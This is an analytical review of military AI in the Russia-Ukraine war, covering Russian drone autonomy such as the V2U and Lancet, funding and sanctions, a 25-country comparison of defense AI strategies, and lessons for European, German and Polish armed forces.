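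In combat, people usually choose the Lancet's target. CSIS explains that a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, whose crew selects a target and passes its coordinates and image to the munition. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could then turn on a feature he called "Ira" for the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to inspect energy facilities and spot fires. ZALA also credits Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person was probably steering. Their view is compatible with the operator's account, since he can leave the feature off. The Lancet is best understood as a remotely controlled weapon with optional help in the last few hundred meters. It can still go wrong in that stretch, as the January 2024 footage of the debris pile showed.

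### Money, chips and emigration

According to Zysk's study, the government's 2019 roadmap for civilian AI called for 56.8 billion rubles over four years, but the December 2022 version provided only 24.6 billion over seven. The yearly average fell from 14.2 billion rubles to about 3.5 billion, a cut of three quarters before inflation. Expected funding from outside the state budget also fell, from 334 billion rubles by 2024 to 111 billion by 2030.

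Zysk said that nobody knew whether military AI had suffered similar cuts. There was little need for them, because Russia planned to spend about 9.5 trillion rubles on its military and security services in 2023, roughly 2,700 times the roadmap's new yearly amount, and the defense ministry could easily have replaced the lost money. The cuts are therefore strong evidence of trouble in the civilian research that the state hoped to draw on, but weak evidence about weapons. The government has since raised its ambitions again. According to CSIS, it revised its strategy in 2024 and aims to raise companies' yearly investment in AI from 123 billion to 850 billion rubles by 2030. Given what happened to the 2019 figures, that target shouldn't be treated as money that will be spent.

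Zysk expected sanctions to hurt Russia most by limiting its access to microprocessors, particularly after the American chipmaker Nvidia suspended sales there. The Russian digital ministry insisted that sanctions had not complicated AI work, because developers could freely download most algorithms, but Zysk considered the situation rather bleak.

Sanctions have affected Russia's drones less than she expected. CSIS examined records of 705 AI-relevant components that Ukraine had recovered from Russian drones. American companies had made more than half of them, including 57 percent of the processors. Chinese companies had made less than 9 percent, though China is the main route by which restricted chips reach Russia. A drone needs only one small computer, often an ordinary commercial product, which is very hard to keep out of a large country. Training advanced AI models takes far more computing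 power, and Russia acknowledges in its own strategy that its access to this is limited. Russian developers mostly adapt foreign models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Russia also lost many of its programmers, who began leaving after the invasion and left faster once mobilization started in September 2022. Zysk doubted that state incentives would make much difference. Goncharuk was less skeptical of Russia's prospects and told Euromaidan Press that the country was investing actively, "with the necessary budget and qualified personnel". Both could be right, because Russia could be short of AI specialists overall and still find enough for a few drone programs.

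Zysk concluded that Russian defense AI was still at an early stage, since Russia had deployed so little of it, and that the country was unlikely to become a global leader under current circumstances. She still expected AI to remain a top priority. Heavy losses, sanctions and economic trouble made AI harder to develop but also made a technological shortcut more attractive.

### Software and drones from outside the arms industry

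Zysk wrote that Russia needed systemic reforms to innovate well and was unlikely to get them under its current regime. The record of Russia's large military software programs supports her view. CSIS describes a tactical command system that went into production by 2018 and then failed in the field, where its data links were unreliable and it had little resistance to jamming. The state institutes that design such systems still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to find out what users need.

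Russian soldiers made do with civilian software. They used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to plan attacks and Discord, a chat platform for gamers, to stream drone video. Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through VPNs. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware circulated among the troops and leaked their locations.

Glaz/Groza, a Russian program whose developer is unknown, replaced some of this improvisation. A drone pilot places the crosshair on a target and clicks once in Glaz, which sends the coordinates to a teammate's tablet running Groza. Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the point of impact and Groza calculates the correction. As with Ukraine's Kropyva, none of these steps requires AI. CSIS reports that the program cut the time from detection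 to impact from hours to a few minutes. It reached units in early 2024 and had become fairly widespread by August 2025.

Russia still lagged in integrating such tools. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones, citing Ukraine's Delta as an example. That August, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a new situational awareness system, with field trials due in the fall.

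Russian volunteers in garage workshops designed the Molniya, a small attack drone made of foam and plywood, and the state then paid to mass-produce it. The first version cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet drone. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancet launches. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya has simple machine vision to finish an attack under jamming, but the software only follows a patch of contrast and movement and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

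In 2021 Kronshtadt, a company that depends on government contracts, presented a large combat drone that would control a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had used such swarms in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Zysk's explanation of why state-led projects disappoint fits Kronshtadt very well. She pays much less attention to people working outside official programs, where she underestimated Russia's ability to adapt. Without reforming its arms industry, the state learned to adopt working inventions and mass-produce them. It did the same with training in August 2024, when the defense ministry set up Rubicon, a drone unit and training center modeled partly on volunteer schools. In 2025 the ministry made uncrewed systems a separate branch of the armed forces.

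### The V2U and the forecast for 2025–2026

The captured V2U drones without operator controls are the strongest evidence that Russia has gone beyond helping an operator with the final approach. Ukraine intercepted them in October and November 2025, according to CSIS. V2Us from June and July still had modems for the mobile phone network.

The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer built for AI, and reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. This combination would be an odd choice for a drone that only had to fly to fixed coordinates, so it suggests that the V2U selects its own targets. The missing modem is weaker evidence, because a missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link.

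The evidence from combat is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. V2Us may also recognize one another by the markings on their wings, though CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference from images.

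CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and this conclusion seems right for the later V2Us. If so, Russia is using the kind of weapon that its diplomats call inadmissible, much as Zysk expected.

Most Russian drones are less advanced. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described two armies still competing to reduce their reliance on human operators. Stepanenko is also quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* as saying that both sides increasingly use machine vision to aid some of their drone operations. This is a fair description of the Molniya, but the article's title is hard to reconcile with the later V2Us.

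Goncharuk's forecast was therefore right about the timing and the reason, which was that Russia would want drones that jamming could not stop. Whether he was right about the numbers depends on what counts as an autonomous robot. If the term includes drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, Russia was launching thousands a month by September 2025. Mass use of fully autonomous weapons was still unproven in the spring of 2026. CSIS gives no production figures for the V2U and describes groups of only six or seven.

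Those numbers could rise quickly if Russia put similar software into a drone it already mass-produces. Ukraine has recovered the same type of Nvidia computer from a Shahed-136, the long-range attack drone that Russia first bought from Iran and now manufactures. The computer alone doesn't show that the Shahed can choose its own targets.

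## The comparison of 25 countries and the lessons for European armed forces

Shortened versions of the Russian and Ukrainian case studies appear in *The Very Long Game*, alongside chapters on 23 countries that were mostly watching the war from outside. In the opening chapter, Borchert finds that armed forces almost everywhere had the same idea of what AI was for. He argues that this idea, which relies on collecting large amounts of data, is poorly suited to war.

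### Six questions for 25 countries

The editors began commissioning the case studies in 2022. Each author explained how one country thinks about defense AI, develops it, organizes it, pays for it, fields it and trains people to use it. The authors used open sources and expert interviews, and Borchert calls the result a snapshot of late 2023 and early 2024. Fourteen of the 25 countries belong to NATO or the EU, and the others include China, Iran, Israel and Taiwan.

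The chapters are easy to compare because they address the same questions, but some answers are much firmer than others. Official thinking is fairly well documented because governments publish strategies, but spending is not. Annual spending ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars or euros to almost $5 billion in the United States, and the definitions differ so much that Borchert considers the totals useless for comparison. He also warns that he sometimes counted a single project as a national focus, which could overstate its importance.

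This caution applies to Borchert's main conclusion about the war. He found that Russia and Ukraine used AI for nearly the same purposes, including reconnaissance, fire support and planning, and he could hardly see how it would help either side. But two armies can use software for the same purpose and get very different results. A list of purposes does not show, for example, that Russia lags in software for managing drones.

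Most of the 25 countries wanted AI to improve what they already did. They fielded it mainly through experiments and single projects, few of which became regular procurement programs. A digitally advanced government did not guarantee progress. Estonia was a leader in online public services, but its military was conservative and concentrated on more immediate needs.

### One field of the matrix

Borchert sorts the countries with a two-by-two matrix. One axis separates a human-centered approach, in which AI assists people, from a technology-centered one, which aims at full machine autonomy. The other separates data-centric from context-aware AI. He puts all 25 countries in the human-centered, data-centric quadrant because nearly all of them treated data as a strategic asset and wanted people to stay in control. Only the United States had officially explored context-aware AI for military use.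 Borchert concludes that no country was disrupting the field, since no government could be sure that going first would be worthwhile.

The single field obscures differences he reports elsewhere in the chapter. He writes that Turkey and Ukraine were already gradually moving toward the technology-centered approach, and describes several others, including Russia and Singapore, as undecided. The matrix fairly represents official doctrine in early 2024 but shows little about how close each country was to abandoning it.

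Borchert names Ukraine and Israel as obvious candidates to move toward machine autonomy. Ukraine had made autonomy a development priority because radio links to drones kept failing, and it had just decided to create a separate branch for uncrewed systems. The forecast was about half right. Ukraine has automated much of a drone's flight, but CSIS found that people still make the decisions to attack. Russia, which is missing from Borchert's list of likely early movers, has probably gone further with the V2U. A comparison based largely on declared policy could easily miss this, because Russia officially rejects weapons outside human control.

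He also noticed that Russian and Chinese priorities overlapped considerably. Both countries were working on target identification, electronic warfare and swarms, which he thought might lead to autonomous systems that find and strike targets even when an enemy dominates the airwaves. Any army that expects heavy jamming has reason to want the same things, so the overlap doesn't show that the two were cooperating. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), raises the more direct concern that NATO could lose a technological competition because battlefield data are being used to train both Russian and Chinese AI models.

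### Whether armies have enough data

Borchert argues against relying on data-centric AI in armed forces. The companies that made it popular get data from consumers in return for free services, but armed forces have no such source. Collecting data takes people, computing power and bandwidth, all of which become scarcer in war. The data then describe the enemy's past behavior, which the enemy can change, and the enemy can also jam the sensors. Borchert concludes that armed forces need context-aware AI, which can produce its own training data by trying out actions in a simulation.

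Such software would have to decide whether to fire at a target. Suppose a drone is approaching an air defense crew that has one interceptor ready, which never misses. Image recognition can identify the drone, but the decision to fire also depends on what might arrive before the crew can reload. Say the drone would do 1 unit of damage, and there is a 30 percent chance that a cruise missile able to do 5 units will arrive in that time. Firing at the drone leaves an expected loss of 1.5 units, while saving the interceptor for the missile loses 1 unit, so the crew should wait. If the chance of a missile is only 10 percent, firing leaves an expected loss of 0.5 units, and the crew should fire.

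Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. Each choice changes the situation, partly at random, and the aim is to find the rule for choosing that gives the best total result. A real battle involves long sequences of such choices, incomplete information and an opponent who adapts. Reinforcement learning, which GhostPlay uses, suits this better than image recognition does. Borchert therefore ends by recommending the type of AI that the project behind his own research group develops.

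The 30 percent is the weak point because somebody has to estimate it, and the obvious way is to study the enemy's past attacks. The builders of a simulation also need to know the speed of the missiles and the range of the radars. Simulated practice can uncover tactics that nobody has recorded, but it still requires data about the enemy.

Borchert also claims more for context-aware AI than he demonstrates. He dismisses the fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict by accident, because he expects this kind of AI to determine when to withdraw, but that is a design goal rather than a demonstrated ability. His most concrete example is the Valkyrie, an experimental American drone that surprised its operators by rolling repeatedly to make the best use of its infrared sensors. This maneuver was useful, but it doesn't show that the software could determine when to stop fighting.

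Ukraine, at least, has plenty of data. Kirichenko (2025) reports that the nonprofit OCHI has gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022, which is used to teach AI about tactics, targets and the effects of weapons. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the company Swarmer has used data from over 82,000 combat missions to make its software fly more like an experienced pilot. The software turns a person's objective into tactical actions for a group of drones, usually three to eight. This is close to the work that Borchert reserves for context-aware AI, and the software learned it from records of past missions.

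Ukrainian commanders also get advice from such records, according to the head of the German army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who has visited their command posts. *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (Siebold, 2026) reports his account that the AI uses four years of war data to work out "how the enemy has acted in similar situations in the past" and recommends countermeasures. Freuding gave no figures on how often the advice was good, and he was arguing for similar tools for the German army, but he had seen the AI in use. It takes the same backward-looking approach that Borchert criticizes.

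Borchert is right that such data age quickly. Kostiuk and colleagues count eight phases in the development of drones over four years, or about one every six months. They also report that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Software trained on the earlier strikes would have kept recommending the shell until its records included enough misses. Unlike an army that is fighting every day, an army at peace can't correct this within weeks.

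Borchert's argument therefore holds much better for Germany than for Ukraine. Freuding wants to train German tools on Ukrainian data and on data from German exercises. The Ukrainian data come from a war in which neither side controls the air, and friendly troops play the enemy in the exercises. Simulation could help make up for these limits, provided its builders keep updating it with data from the war. NATO seems to take a similar view. According to Defence24's *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of multi-domain operations*, the alliance's 2026 strategies treat data, AI and simulation as connected foundations.

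### Lessons for European armed forces

Since *Beware the Hype*, Borchert has most consistently recommended changing concepts, organization and culture along with technology. Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia, supports him. Sweijs and colleagues report that Ukrainian drone specialists eliminated two battalions in a day after NATO troops moved in dense columns with little concealment. More drones would not have hidden the battalions' vehicles. But equipment is also a problem. France took six months to deliver 1,000 reconnaissance drones to its army, while Ukraine uses an estimated 10,000 drones of all kinds a day.

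Both 2026 studies treat the speed of learning as central. Kostiuk and colleagues call NATO's main weakness a "learning gap" and want the alliance to treat Ukraine as an instructor. Sweijs and colleagues are more selective. They describe a Ukrainian program in which units earn points for verified strikes and exchange the points for better equipment. This rewards invention, but it also helps the strongest brigades pull further ahead, and casualty rates within a single corps have ranged from 5 to 50 percent. Sweijs and colleagues advise European armies to experiment with such competition while keeping central safeguards, because a small army can't tolerate weak brigades.

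Borchert also saw reason to follow both sides of the war, and thought Russia deserved attention for how it fed battlefield lessons back into its industry and strategy. Sweijs and colleagues add that NATO would face the Russian army of 2026, 2030 or 2035, not the one that invaded in 2022. These lessons clearly apply to research plans. Only about a third of Borchert's 25 countries were developing AI for electronic warfare, and AI for air defense and fire support ranked lower still. He wondered whether the war would change those priorities. It should, because jamming has for several years decided whether many drones reach their targets.

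He was more doubtful about copying Ukraine's methods of combining data, because he thought privacy and data-sharing rules would prevent most EU and NATO countries from doing so. That is too sweeping. Privacy law is a serious obstacle to something like Ukraine's use of the American company Clearview AI, whose facial recognition has identified more than 230,000 Russians, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. It is a much smaller obstacle to a shared map of enemy howitzers. NATO has already bought Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and finding targets, for its higher headquarters.

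Sweijs and colleagues instead object to Maven because it makes European forces dependent on one American company. They point to Starlink, whose owner restricted Ukraine's offensive use of the network. No European system compares with Delta, so they recommend building one, first as a fallback and eventually as a replacement. Freuding cares more about speed. He doesn't rule out a European product but thinks American ones may have practical advantages because they are already in use. The two positions are compatible if Europe pays for an American system now and also for the development of a European one, which Sweijs and colleagues don't expect before the early 2030s.

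Borchert also worries about defense AI spreading to armed groups. He suggests that Iran could have groups such as Hezbollah test new uses of AI before its own forces adopt them, and he expects context-aware AI to be especially hard to contain because it depends more on mathematical skill than on data. Simpler AI will also be hard to contain. The head of a Ukrainian nonprofit told Kirichenko that targeting software can be added to a drone for about $25. But cheap kits do not necessarily work. A Ukrainian developer told Kirichenko that poorly trained do-it-yourself kits flooded the front in 2024 and soon failed. Governments probably have a better chance of restricting expert help and combat data than parts, which even sanctions have not kept out of Russian drones.

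Borchert suggests that lessons from Ukraine could speed up Germany's work on AI for planning and tactics, especially in air and missile defense. GhostPlay works in this field itself, but the need is real. Sweijs and colleagues note that Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles on one day in July 2025. A Geran-2 long-range drone costs an estimated $30,000 to $80,000, while a modern Patriot interceptor costs at least $4 million, or 50 to 130 times as much. AI could help a crew decide which threats justify an expensive missile. It would help far more if the crew also had the guns and interceptor drones that Sweijs and colleagues recommend, because otherwise the crew can only waste a missile on a drone or let it through.

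### Germany and Poland

*Master and Servant* (2023), the Observatory's study of its own country, Germany, is harsh. Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky interviewed more than a dozen senior military and industry experts for it. The "master" is the set of habits and procedures that new ideas have to fit into, and the "servant" is AI, which Germans accept as a tool under human control. The study attributes this view of AI to a political culture in which the acceptability of military force matters more than what it achieves. One interviewee said that AI served "humanitarian precision". Most projects dealt with command and reconnaissance, which were easier to defend politically than weapons. Planners also did not ask for technology they did not know about.

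Borchert and colleagues roughly estimate that Germany spent about €50 million a year on AI software for defense. According to the version in *The Very Long Game*, this figure includes AI projects at their own university, a guess at spending on a future combat aircraft, and a reserve for projects they didn't know of. Even twice that amount would have been small for a country that had just created a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces.

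The study's first demand was that the defense ministry say more precisely what AI should add to the Bundeswehr's abilities. Freuding has since done some of this for the army. He wants AI to speed up analysis that now takes hundreds of people several days, so that Germany can act faster than an enemy can decide. But in March 2026 the army had not yet chosen a product. He also insisted that soldiers would always make the decisions. Ukraine adopted AI quickly while people still approved most attacks, which suggests that Germany's delay is due more to slow procedures than to this requirement.

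Poland, which borders both Ukraine and Russia, was not among the 25 countries. The Observatory added it to its series with *Guarding the alliance's eastern frontiers* (Lipka, Wernik and Dzięgiel, 2025). In March 2025, the Polish defense minister announced a military AI strategy running to 2039 and a new AI Implementation Center within the country's cyber command (300polityka, *Kosiniak-Kamysz zapowiada stworzenie Centrum Implementacji Sztucznej Inteligencji*, 2025). The center has since completed five pilot projects, mainly in cybersecurity and battlefield awareness (Warsaw Business Journal, *Military in Poland developing command and cyber defense systems*). That is a quick start, but pilot projects can still fail to become regular programs, as many did in Borchert's comparison.

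Poland could also learn by building drones with Ukraine. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *Strategic pathways for Polish Ukrainian drone cooperation* (2026) recommends a "Bilateral first, NATO later" approach, in which the two countries would begin joint research and production, then expand the successful projects through NATO's procurement and standards. Early products might not fit allied systems, but drones change about every six months, so a design that had to wait for a common standard could be out of date before production began.
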